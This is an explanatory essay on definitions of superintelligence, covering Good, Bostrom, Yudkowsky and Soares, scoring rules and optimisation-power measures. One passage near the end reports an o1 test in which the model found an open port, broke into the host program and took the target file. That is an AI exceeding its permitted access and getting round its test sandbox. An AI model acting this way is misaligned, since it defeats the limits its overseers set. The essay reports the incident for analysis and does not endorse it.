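# What "superintelligence" means: definitions by prediction and optimisation, and the problem of "far surpass"

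## The common form of the definitions

Superintelligence is a mind, so far hypothetical, that greatly exceeds human beings across nearly all cognitive work. Most discussion concerns artificial superintelligence, or ASI, though the best-known definitions would also include an enhanced brain. Writers often divide the work of such a mind into modelling the world and bringing about chosen outcomes in it. Forecasters put dates on superintelligence, safety researchers base arguments about human extinction on it, and legislators have begun to use the word in bills. They do not all mean the same thing by it, and they disagree mostly about the meaning of words such as "greatly", "humans" and "nearly all".

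### From "far surpass" to "greatly exceeds"

The phrase "far surpass" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good used this definition to argue that such a machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every such activity could design better machines than they can.

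Later authors usually start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". These fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creativity in science. A superintelligence could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can perform tasks that no individual can, but he did not consider them intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

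His later wording varied. Within the year, Bostrom had replaced "much smarter" with "greatly outperforms" in *FAQ* (1998), apparently without thinking the change mattered. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short answer to a question from the website Edge, described a general intellect which "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". The 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the idea to a wide public, gave a definition that Bostrom called tentative, quoted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

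Between 1998 and 2014, Bostrom replaced "smarter" with "cognitive performance", which moves the test from a trait of the mind to the results it gets. He also replaced "the best human brains" with "humans", which appears to lower the bar. He probably did not mean to lower it, because another definition in the same book makes the comparison with the best humans. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a critical lecture at Gresham College, quotes him on intellects that outperform "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". This definition covers "many" domains rather than "virtually all". According to Wilks, Bostrom conceded that it was vague.

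The 2014 book also allows collectives to count as superintelligent. It distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises as doing what a human does but faster, combining many smaller intellects, and carrying out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. An ordinary company would presumably still not qualify, but the reason would now be its poor performance and no longer that it is a collective.

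### Five blanks

Side by side, these definitions look like one sentence with gaps in it. A superintelligence exceeds some comparator, at some quantity, in some range of domains, by some margin, when each side has certain resources and a certain amount of time. (A domain is a class of problems in which one can compare performance, such as chess or weather forecasting.) Good and Bostrom filled the gaps like this:

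| Blank | 1965 | 1998 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | success at "intellectual activities"; no measure | being "smarter"; no measure | "cognitive performance"; no measure |
| Domains | all | practically every field | virtually all "of interest"; elsewhere "many very general" ones |
| Comparator | any man, however clever | the best human brains | humans; elsewhere the best current human minds |
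| Margin | "far" | "much" | "greatly" |
| Resources and time | open | open | open |

The bottom row is entirely empty, and the rows for quantity and margin contain words instead of measurements. These gaps are acceptable in a philosophical essay, but they would prevent a regulator from deciding whether a particular system fell under a ban.

Good's definition, read literally, covers every person and every intellectual activity, so the machine has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at diplomacy, each by a wide margin. A system that equalled the leading expert in every field but surpassed none of them would fail this test in every field, even though no human has ever had such a range and the system would be far better than any individual as an all-rounder. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that a broad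 system at expert level would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though it sets its own bar higher.

The range of domains raises a counting problem. For a survey of AI researchers, Müller and Bostrom defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They later thought it might have been better to say what "most" meant. It could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most working people are employed, and these could give quite different answers, since a long list of rare occupations may employ few people. One respondent wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" was.

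A mind can surpass people simply by being faster. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom described "weak superintelligence", an intellect with about the abilities of a human brain but much greater speed. If such a mind runs a thousand times faster than an equally able person, it gets a thousand days of thought in a one-day contest and should easily win at anything that rewards thinking. If the person gets a thousand days to the fast mind's one, the two do equally well. Whether the fast mind far surpasses the person therefore depends on how much time each is allowed, which neither Good nor Bostrom specified in his definition.

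Resources cause a similar difficulty. People can do more with textbooks and computers than without them, so a human standard rises as technology improves. Genewein and colleagues point out that if humans may use any tool they can build, they could meet any challenge by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. To rule this out, they require a superintelligence to reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. These figures are arbitrary, but they make the standard specific. They also set a far higher bar than "any man however clever", because the comparison is with a group the size of a research field.

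### What the mind is better at: prediction and steering

One common way to fill the first blank is with two abilities, prediction and steering (also called optimisation). Prediction is assigning probabilities to what one will observe, such as a 30 per cent chance that the motorway to the airport will be jammed. Steering is choosing actions so that outcomes rank high by some goal, such as picking a road in order to reach the gate on time. Someone can be good at one without being good at the other. A skilled traffic forecaster may still miss flights because of indecision, and a taxi driver may nearly always arrive on time without being able to estimate the probability of a jam.

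In the 2014 book Bostrom assembles an ideal agent from a learning rule and a decision rule, which correspond closely to these abilities. The agent starts with a probability for every way the world could be, with simpler worlds more probable. When it observes something, it sets the probability of every world that conflicts with the observation to zero and scales up the rest so that they again sum to one. That is the learning rule. For the decision rule, the agent needs a utility function U, which gives each possible world w a number for how desirable it is. It then picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

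EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w), summed over all possible worlds w.

For the traveller, catching the flight counts as 1 and missing it as 0. The motorway gets them there unless there is a jam, which has a 30% chance, so its expected utility is 0.7. If the back road gets them there 85% of the time, its expected utility is 0.85 and they should take it. Then the radio reports that the motorway is clear. This rules out the worlds with a jam, so the motorway's expected utility rises to 1 and they should take it instead. Better prediction leads to better steering here only because the traveller acts on the news.

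No physical computer could run this agent in full. Bostrom gives the example of a screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each on or off. The screen has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, which is more than the number of computations anyone expects ever to take place in the observable universe. The ideal is useful as a standard for judging approximations. Researchers have also proposed numerical measures, a logarithmic score for forecasts and "optimisation power" for steering.

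Whether a system counts as superhuman can depend on which quantity is measured. In a table of game-playing programs, Bostrom lists IBM's Watson, which defeated two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, as superhuman. Wilks attributes the victory largely to Watson's speed on the buzzer, because it had no nerves between brain and arm to slow it. Bostrom's label is correct if the quantity is winning at *Jeopardy!*, but the match is weak evidence that Watson was superhuman in knowledge or in understanding the questions.

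### Why "far" needs more than a ranking

Suppose the quantity is settled. "Far" still requires a scale on which distances mean something, and not every set of numbers provides one.

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, so the winner may have been ahead by a hundredth of a second or by an hour. The differences between the numbers have no meaning, so 1, 2, 3 could be replaced by 1, 2, 100 or any other numbers that keep the same order.

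Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful too. The step from 20 to 40 degrees is twice the step from 10 to 20. In Fahrenheit the same three temperatures are 50, 68 and 104, and the larger step is still twice the smaller. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, because the zero point of each scale is a convention, and in Fahrenheit 68 is not twice 50. Length has a true zero, so it forms a ratio scale. Two metres is twice as long as one metre, and the ratio is the same in feet.

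Calling a machine better than every human requires only an ordinal scale. Calling it "far better" requires at least an interval scale and a decision about how big a difference counts as far. "Twice as intelligent" would require a ratio scale. Rankings against people also cannot show differences between machines that have surpassed every human, which is where superintelligence begins. One can place a mediocre chess program by counting the humans above it, but once a program has passed the world champion, the count stays at zero however much the program improves. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, and the program Logistello won all six of its games against Takeshi Murakami, the world champion at Othello. Both rank first and appear in Bostrom's table as superhuman, although the match scores suggest very different margins.

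Speed is the easy case, because time has a true zero and "ten times faster" makes sense. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. Quality is harder, and *Superintelligence 5* finds no obvious way to multiply it by a factor, particularly as a system's quality can improve in several different ways. When Müller and Bostrom designed their survey, they had a more basic doubt about whether intelligence can be compared as "more" or "less" along a single dimension.

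### AGI, narrow superhuman AI and superintelligence

The blanks also distinguish superintelligence, which requires both breadth and a margin, from two related concepts. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. It covers many domains, but the comparator is an ordinary person and no margin is required. Genewein and colleagues set it at the level of the median human. A narrow superhuman system exceeds the best people, perhaps enormously, but only in one domain or a few. Genewein and colleagues give the examples of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

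People have mistaken success in a narrow domain for a sign of broad ability before. Bostrom recounts that a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor was enough to play chess at grandmaster level, and that the resulting program could only play chess. Experts in the 1950s had thought chess was close to the core of human intellect, and it was once reasonable to suppose that a program this strong would need abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of its opponent's thinking.

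Genewein and colleagues point out that current AI models already exceed humans in many respects but are not general enough to count as AGI, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks when it arrives. Capabilities that are far above human level in some domains and below it in others are called jagged. Whether a jagged system counts as superintelligent depends heavily on how the definition specifies the domains, because the same system may be superhuman in "many" of them and fall well short of "virtually all".

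The survey by Müller and Bostrom asked about something different from superintelligence as Bostrom's 2014 book defines it. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups of experts how likely it was that, within two years and within thirty years of human-level machine intelligence, there would be a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answers were 10 per cent for two years and 75 per cent for thirty; among the most-cited AI authors they were 5 and 50. Bostrom's book presents these results as estimates of the time from human level to superintelligence. But the survey's wording is stricter than the book's definition in comparing the machine with every human, and looser in covering only "most professions". A machine could meet the survey's description and still be poor at much of what people do with their minds. The 75 per cent is therefore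 a forecast of something that may arrive earlier than superintelligence in the book's sense.

Arguments about risk depend on the same words. Good could infer that his machine would be superb at designing machines because his definition covered all intellectual activities. Bostrom wrote of "every significant cognitive domain" in 2009, so he could still say that a superintelligence would by definition be much better than people at inventing. With "virtually all", this no longer strictly follows, because machine design might be an exception. It would be an odd exception, but the claim now needs evidence about what such a system can do. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* goes further and calls the treatment of intelligence the biggest problem with the argument in Bostrom's book.

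## Defined as better prediction and better steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the subject of superintelligence since 2001. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Their argument needs a definition of intelligence that fits machines very unlike people, and they define it by two kinds of work, prediction and steering. By their definition, as quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a superintelligence is "much more capable than any human", and its lead has to extend to "almost every sort" of problem in both kinds of work.

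This definition specifies a quantity, which Good and Bostrom left vague, but it gives the margin only as "much" and leaves resources and time unspecified. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish superhuman AI, which may be only mildly smarter than the best individuals, from superintelligent AI, with which even real-world groups of people could not compete in any practically important domain. They call both definitions very rough, and the book mostly uses the terms interchangeably. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, requires a superintelligence to surpass humans substantially in "all capacities". A machine that was worse than people at one obscure skill could meet the book's definition but not this one.

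### Intelligence as a kind of work

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain their approach by comparing intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but they are all engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. In the same way, anything that does the work of intelligence counts as intelligent, whatever it is made of.

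The stock market, for example, predicts share prices. Today's price is a good guide to tomorrow's because anyone who spots a mistake can get rich by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars by judging Bank of America better than the market did, but almost nobody can do that for most companies. The chess program Stockfish is an example of steering. A human opponent cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*

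Yudkowsky had long wanted a definition that was not modelled on people. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) he imagined the Wright brothers judging their aeroplane by a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon, with marks for wingspan. An IQ test would be about as unsuitable for judging machines. Defining intelligence by the work it does also keeps attention on consequences. He and Soares argue in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* that if a machine did world-class science thousands of times faster than the best scientists, its effects would be enormous whether or not people called it intelligent. They add that nobody needs a precise definition to be in danger, just as a forest fire burns people who know no chemistry. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks the danger is only a matter of words, but it does not help anyone decide whether a particular system is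 superintelligent.

Some researchers would not accept that doing the work is enough for intelligence. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a calculator or computer that does sums faster and more accurately than people is not more intelligent than them. Yudkowsky and Soares can largely agree, since a calculator does one small part of the work and their definition of superintelligence requires nearly all of it. But their definition then depends heavily on how many "sorts" of problem a system can handle, and they do not say how to count them.

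### Grading a forecast

There is a strong case for using a single measure of prediction. Suppose a forecaster thinks the sky has an 80% chance of being blue and a 20% chance of being grey. The forecaster announces a probability q for blue and 1 − q for grey, then looks out of the window. What grade should the forecast get?

A natural first idea is to make the grade equal to the number the forecaster gave to the right answer. Without a limit, the forecaster would give every answer an astronomically large number, so the numbers must sum to at most 100%. Even then the rule fails. The forecaster expects to earn q with probability 0.8 and 1 − q with probability 0.2, which comes to

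0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

The average score keeps rising until q = 1. Announcing 100% scores 0.8 on average, while announcing the honest 80% scores only 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64 because it leaves out the 0.04 from grey days.) A program trained on this rule would learn to announce 100% for whichever outcome it rated most likely.

The logarithmic score repairs this. The grade is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so the expected grade is

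0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q).

A small increase in q now raises the first term in proportion to 0.8/q and lowers the second in proportion to 0.2/(1 − q). At q = 0.8 both are equal to 1 and cancel. Below that the gain is larger and above it the loss is larger, so the honest answer is the best one. The same reasoning works for any probability, not just 80%. With logarithms to base 2, which give a score in bits, the two rules compare like this:

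| Announced chance of blue | Average grade, raw probability | Average grade, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.56 | −0.85 |
| 80% (honest) | 0.68 | −0.72 |
| 95% | 0.77 | −0.92 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

The last entry is minus infinity because a forecaster who claims certainty will sometimes be wrong, and the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

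Other scores also reward honesty, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the logarithm because it adds up across questions. Suppose the forecaster also gives a 90% chance that the ground is dry, whatever the colour of the sky. The probability of "blue and dry" is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if the day is blue and dry, the forecaster gets −0.47 whether the examiner asks one combined question or two separate ones. The quadratic score, which adds up the squared errors, also rewards honesty, but it depends on how the examiner divides the questions. For the same day, the penalty is 0.10 for two separate questions and about 0.118 for the combined one.

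The uniqueness claim is easy to check if the grade, S(x), depends only on the probability x given to what happened. For a combined question to get the same grade as its parts added together, S(xy) must equal S(x) + S(y), and the only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of the logarithm. Developers train today's language models with the logarithmic score.

The logarithmic score suits a definition that includes the word "far" because differences in the score have a clear meaning. If one forecaster beats another by an average of one bit per question over ten questions, the first gave the actual sequence of events 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much probability as the second did. The size of the lead still depends on the questions. Nobody can average better than −1 bit per toss when predicting a fair coin, and nearly everyone scores close to the maximum of zero on whether the sun will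 rise. A test made up of such questions would show no gap between a superintelligence and a sensible adult. The choice of questions therefore affects the result, and it is less objective than the scoring.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the existence of one good score that two minds with the same starting information should make more and more similar predictions as they improve, because there is only one reality to predict. Any competent system that watches the sky through a webcam will expect blue, grey or black, not plaid. More data and computing power may therefore correct a predictor's mistakes without anyone having to identify them.

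### Steering, and why the goal stays open

Steering lacks this kind of convergence, and a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern shows why. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles and meets four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences never run in a circle. If it ranks three gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst is as good to it as the middle one. Mixing two gambles with an equal share of a third doesn't change its preference between them. Such an agent behaves as if it had a utility function and always picked the gamble with the highest expected utility.

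An agent's utilities come from its choices. Suppose someone prefers cake to fruit and fruit to nothing. We can set the utility of cake at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0. The utility of fruit is then the chance of cake at which the person finds a gamble between cake and nothing exactly as good as fruit for certain. If that chance is 70%, fruit has a utility of 0.7.

Breaking the conditions can be wasteful. Someone who will pay a cent to swap a pear for an apple, another to swap the apple for an orange and a third to swap the orange for a pear ends up with the original pear and three cents fewer. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of behaviour inefficient. They also use the example of Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, misses, and decides that they were probably sour. His failure at steering has distorted his prediction. If a rabbit later offers to fetch the grapes for a small fee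 and the fox refuses, then either he wasted energy on the jump or he is now turning down grapes worth having.

They conclude that an efficient agent has two tasks, forming beliefs and satisfying preferences. (The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but a related theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage derives both probabilities and utilities from choices.) The agent's beliefs can be right or wrong, but none of the four conditions concerns what it should want, so its utility function is a free parameter. If Alice loves pepperoni pizza and Bob loves pineapple, a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob, and an observer has to know their tastes to judge their skill. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think better prediction alone will not give a machine goals that people would approve of.

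*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* supports Yudkowsky and Soares on the goal. Its version of decision theory treats the choice of what to maximise as a personal matter, settled before any decision. But it leaves open which decision rule to use, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as settled. A decision maker may maximise expected utility, pick the action whose worst result is least bad (maximin), or pick the action whose largest possible regret is smallest (minimax regret). The paper does not rank any of these rules as more intelligent than the others. If that is right, two equally good steerers with the same goal and the same information could still act differently when they do not know the probabilities.

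### Optimisation power

Steering is hard to measure when an agent's goal can be anything. We can't directly compare the utilities that two agents achieve, because the zero and the unit of each utility function are arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so a utility of 50 for one agent isn't necessarily better than a utility of 5 for another.

Yudkowsky's solution, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), uses only the order in which an agent ranks the outcomes. Take all the possible outcomes, count those that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it got, and calculate

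optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved).

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Agent A brings about the best of them, which gives log₂(1,024 ÷ 1) = 10 bits. Agent B brings about the fourth best, which gives log₂(1,024 ÷ 4) = 8 bits. Picking an outcome at random would do as well as A once in 1,024 tries and as well as B once in 256. The number of bits measures how surprising the result would be if nothing had been aiming at it, not how much the result matters. If the survival of the world depends on one switch that is equally likely to be on or off, setting it correctly takes one bit.

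The observer also has to avoid inventing the goal after seeing the outcome. Thirty coin tosses always produce some sequence, and an observer could credit a mind with 30 bits of optimisation by claiming it had wanted exactly that sequence. Under Yudkowsky's test, stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens by more than the length of the statement. A goal made up to fit the thirty tosses fails this test because stating it takes as long as listing the tosses.

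A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* raised a harder problem. Suppose a task is to output ten million identical bits. Only two outputs succeed, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. If the ten million bits must instead form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file, many more outputs succeed, so success counts as fewer bits. Yet the song is much harder to produce than the identical bits, which take only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once. It would be the harder task for someone who could only try outputs at random and be told "yes" or "no". He would build a separate, more complicated measure of what impresses people on top of optimisation power. His answer is consistent, but it means that a trivial program can have a very high score, so a large number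 of bits in one domain is not evidence of superintelligence.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as raw bits. The "cross-domain" part excludes a program that can only play chess. It also allows for creative shortcuts, because in real life, unlike in chess, a player can pluck the opponent's queen off the board. He included "efficient" in answer to another reader, who had pointed out that wealth and power also help people to achieve unlikely things, and he proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He did not want natural selection, which took billions of years to design remarkable animals, to look as intelligent as human engineers, who would have done far better with the same time and number of experiments.

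The economist Robin Hanson objected that simple division makes little sense, and suggested a production function, which describes how output changes as each input changes. Yudkowsky conceded that dividing was "very naive". In his example, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second is probably much better designed. If each operation tried one random outcome, a trillion tries would find something worth about 40 bits, and two trillion would find something worth about 41, because each extra bit takes twice as many tries. The second mind therefore did about 39 bits better than random search would have done with the same number of operations.

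He did not accept Hanson's alternative either. Economists can use market prices to put a common value on different inputs, but that relies on the judgment of traders, who may be stupid, and the relative value of memory and processor time may differ from one mind to another. He was willing to accept a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking. Another reader pointed out that nobody knows how the first mind in the example would do with two trillion operations, or the second with one trillion, so the mind that does better with fewer operations might do worse with more.

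In a later forum discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant argued that the original measure already implicitly accounts for the use of resources such as processor cycles and memory. That works if using them affects the outcome the agent is trying to reach, but it doesn't help to compare agents that have different amounts of these resources. Another participant thought the measure had little practical use. Yudkowsky had already said that nobody could calculate it exactly for most real problems, and he regarded it as an ideal for judging practical methods.

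### Counting the outcomes differently

Even as an ideal, the measure depends on the list of outcomes. In the earlier example, A scored 10 bits and B scored 8 by getting the best and fourth best of 1,024 outcomes. Adding 1,047,552 outcomes that are worthless to both agents brings the total to 1,048,576, or 2²⁰. A still gets the best and B the fourth best, but their scores rise to 20 and 18 bits. A's lead in optimisation power falls from 25% to about 11%, although neither agent has done anything differently. The gap is still 2 bits. As with degrees Celsius, the difference between two scores is meaningful but their ratio is not. This is another reason to doubt dividing by resources, which treats the zero point as real.

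The difference between two scores also depends on how outcomes are counted. Suppose we split the second best of the original 1,024 outcomes into 13 variants that differ in some detail nobody cares about, such as the colour of a door. There are now 1,036 outcomes, and 16 of them are at least as good as B's: the best one, the 13 variants, the third best and the fourth best. A's score hardly changes, at about 10.02 bits, but B's falls to about 6.02. The gap has grown from 2 bits to 4 only because the same possibilities are described in more detail. Unless there is a correct way to count outcomes, optimisation power cannot measure how far ahead A is.

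One remedy is to weight the outcomes by probability. *Measuring Optimization Power* already allowed for this, and Matt MacDermott and Alexander Oldenziel made it the basis of their review, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023). They start from a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. A score of 2 bits then means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four. Splitting an outcome into 13 variants doesn't change the score, because the variants together have the same probability as the original. Adding worthless outcomes matters only if they take some of the default probability away from the others.

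Someone still has to choose the default, which one commenter on the review called the entire problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so getting one counts for a different number of bits depending on where the agent is. If one button produces the best possible world and the button next to it produces a taco, pressing the first counts for vastly more, though both are equally easy to press. Another objection was that the default describes somebody's beliefs, so an observer who understood an agent completely would not be surprised by anything it did. The reply was that the observer should ask how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present. This makes sense as a definition, but the observer must work out what the world would be like without the agent, and people may reasonably disagree about that.

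### What later measures gained and lost

A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. MacDermott and Oldenziel thought that getting the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is nearly as bad as the worst. They tried measuring utilities from the worst outcome upwards and calculating what share of the default total came from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding a catastrophe with zero probability can make the score arbitrarily low. They also examined John Wentworth's proposal to turn a utility function into a probability distribution, so that maximising utility becomes the same as making the world easy to describe. Doubling all the utilities then doubles the number of bits, even though the agent's preferences haven't changed.

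In a sequel that August, the two authors wrote down what a good measure should do. It should change smoothly. It should not depend on the unit or on the zero of the utility function. It should be zero when expected utility has not changed, and higher whenever expected utility is higher. Finally, the score for a random mixture of two actions should be the corresponding average of their separate scores. They proved that the only measures with all six properties are rescaled versions of expected utility. A simple example is

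(expected utility achieved − expected utility by default) ÷ (utility of outcome X − utility of outcome Y),

where X is better than Y and both are fixed in advance. X and Y work like the boiling and freezing points of water on a thermometer. Anyone may choose them, and the choice sets the size of a degree. The authors had hoped for something that would add to expected utility as Shannon's measure of information adds to probability, and they took the result as moderately strong evidence that no measure with all six properties would do so. It is an impossibility result in that informal sense, since the six conditions do not contradict each other.

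Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six. In one of these failures, it can assign more optimisation power to the worse decision. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and each has a default probability of one third. A cautious action guarantees the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. A reckless action has an even chance of the best and the worst, so its expected utility is only 2. But the cautious action scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, while the reckless one averages about 0.79, because the best outcome is worth 1.58 bits and the worst is worth none.

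The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the averaging condition instead. His measure is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well as the agent did, so an agent gets no credit for effects that don't improve the result. The size of the change is the average loss in logarithmic score for a forecaster who uses the new probabilities when the default ones still hold. This links the measurement of steering to that of prediction, and the measure satisfies the other five conditions. However, if an agent makes its favourite outcome certain, a forecaster who expects that outcome gives every other outcome a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite. Two agents that always succeed would therefore both have infinite scores, even if one had a much harder task.

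### Whether prediction and steering come apart

Prediction and steering have separate measures, but a mind may not be able to keep them separate. Predicting the physical world sometimes requires a new theory, and developing one requires experiments. A physicist who finds halfway through building an apparatus that it needs stronger magnets has to change the plan, which is steering. Even deciding what to think about, and in what order, is a form of steering.

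Yudkowsky and Soares raise this difficulty themselves, and reply that they are distinguishing two kinds of work, not two parts of a mind. They say a mind that works well behaves roughly as if it had probabilities and a direction, but need not have a separate part for each. They conclude that nobody can make a superintelligence safe by building one that only predicts, because superhuman prediction would itself involve planning. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) joins the two even more closely, by combining accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. It counts only benefits that rest on the agent's own predictions, so lottery winnings would not count.

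*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book in the magazine Reason, objects that defining intelligence as both understanding and acting builds the conclusion into the premise. If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system is by definition an agent that shapes the world. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey time without clearing the traffic. The review also rejects the argument from experiments. If some predictions need experiments, a system that cannot act will not make them. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate, but it would not control the weather.

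The review is right that a system can predict without steering much, but such a system is not a counterexample to the definition of superintelligence, which requires both. A machine that far surpassed everyone at forecasting but could do nothing else would not qualify, and the definition leaves open whether such a machine is possible or safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that capable systems will steer, because training on hard and varied problems reinforces the habit of persisting through obstacles.

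Here the evidence favours them over the review, which describes language models as prediction without steering and says that the planning and goal-setting parts of AI agents rely on traditional, hand-built techniques. SuperSummary recounts a case from the book in which one of the test servers failed to start while OpenAI was testing its language model o1 in 2024. Following a plan that no programmer had written for it, the model found an open port, broke into the program that hosted the test and copied the file it was supposed to obtain.

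## Defined as leaving humans nothing to correct

Yudkowsky also developed a definition under which a mind is superintelligent if people can no longer find anything to correct in its beliefs and choices. This avoids having to measure how good the mind is. He worked it out in the mid-2010s on Arbital, a wiki where he wrote most of the pages about AI.

### Five grades of performance

In *Superintelligent*, a page last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky sorts a machine's performance in a domain into five grades. Most of the examples below come from a longer list in Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*.

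| Grade | Performance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | worse than most humans | a chess program of 1966, next to a master |
| Par-human | about as good as most humans, better in places and worse in others | a home computer's chess in 1991, next to a strong amateur |
| Weakly superhuman | better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time | Deep Blue in 1997 |
| Strongly superhuman | better than all humans by a significant margin | a computer's speed at arithmetic |
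| Optimal | impossible to improve on | checkers programs since 2007 |

On this account, a superintelligence is strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. The words "or at least optimal" allow for games like tic-tac-toe, where people quickly learn a strategy that guarantees a draw, so even a perfect player can only draw with a competent child. Without this exception, no mind could qualify. The exception covers only the abstract game. In a real game that it badly wanted to win, a superintelligence might sabotage its opponent, which Yudkowsky treats as play in a different and much richer domain, the real world.

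The rule still has a problem with scores just below the maximum. Suppose the best person remembers 97 out of 100 items in a memory test and a machine remembers 99. The machine is not optimal, and even a perfect score would not beat the person by much. Read literally, the rule disqualifies the machine from superintelligence because it forgot one item.

### Efficiency

Arbital's other idea handles such cases better. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient within a domain, relative to a group of people, if it never makes an error that those people can systematically predict. This sense of "efficient" comes from the efficient market hypothesis, whereas Yudkowsky used the word in "efficient cross-domain optimization" to mean saving resources.

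Epistemic efficiency concerns prediction. An agent has it if nobody can tell in advance in which direction its estimates will be wrong. The nearest familiar example is the share prices of large companies, which hardly anyone can outguess. A price may turn out to be far off, but if someone claims they can predict 10% moves a month ahead, it is sensible to conclude that they are mistaken.

An efficient agent can therefore be ignorant. A superintelligence would not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms there are in the Sun, and its estimate might well be 10% off. But suppose someone expects the estimate to be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are so light. If that reasoning is any good, the superintelligence can follow it too and divide its estimate by 0.9. The person then has no reason to expect an error in either direction.

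Instrumental efficiency concerns steering. An agent has it if nobody can name a policy that would serve the agent's own goal better than the policy it follows. Let U be the agent's utility function, π₀ the policy that someone says it will follow, and π₁ an alternative that a human has thought of. If, as far as people can see,

E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁],

then by default the claim that the agent will follow π₀ is wrong. Arbital's usual example is a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. If somebody says it will adopt a plan that yields a million paperclips, and a listener can think of one that yields two million, the listener should expect it not to adopt the first. It may not adopt the second either, because there may be a third plan that is better still. If it does choose the first plan after all, then either that plan is better than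 it looked or the listener's plan has a hidden flaw.

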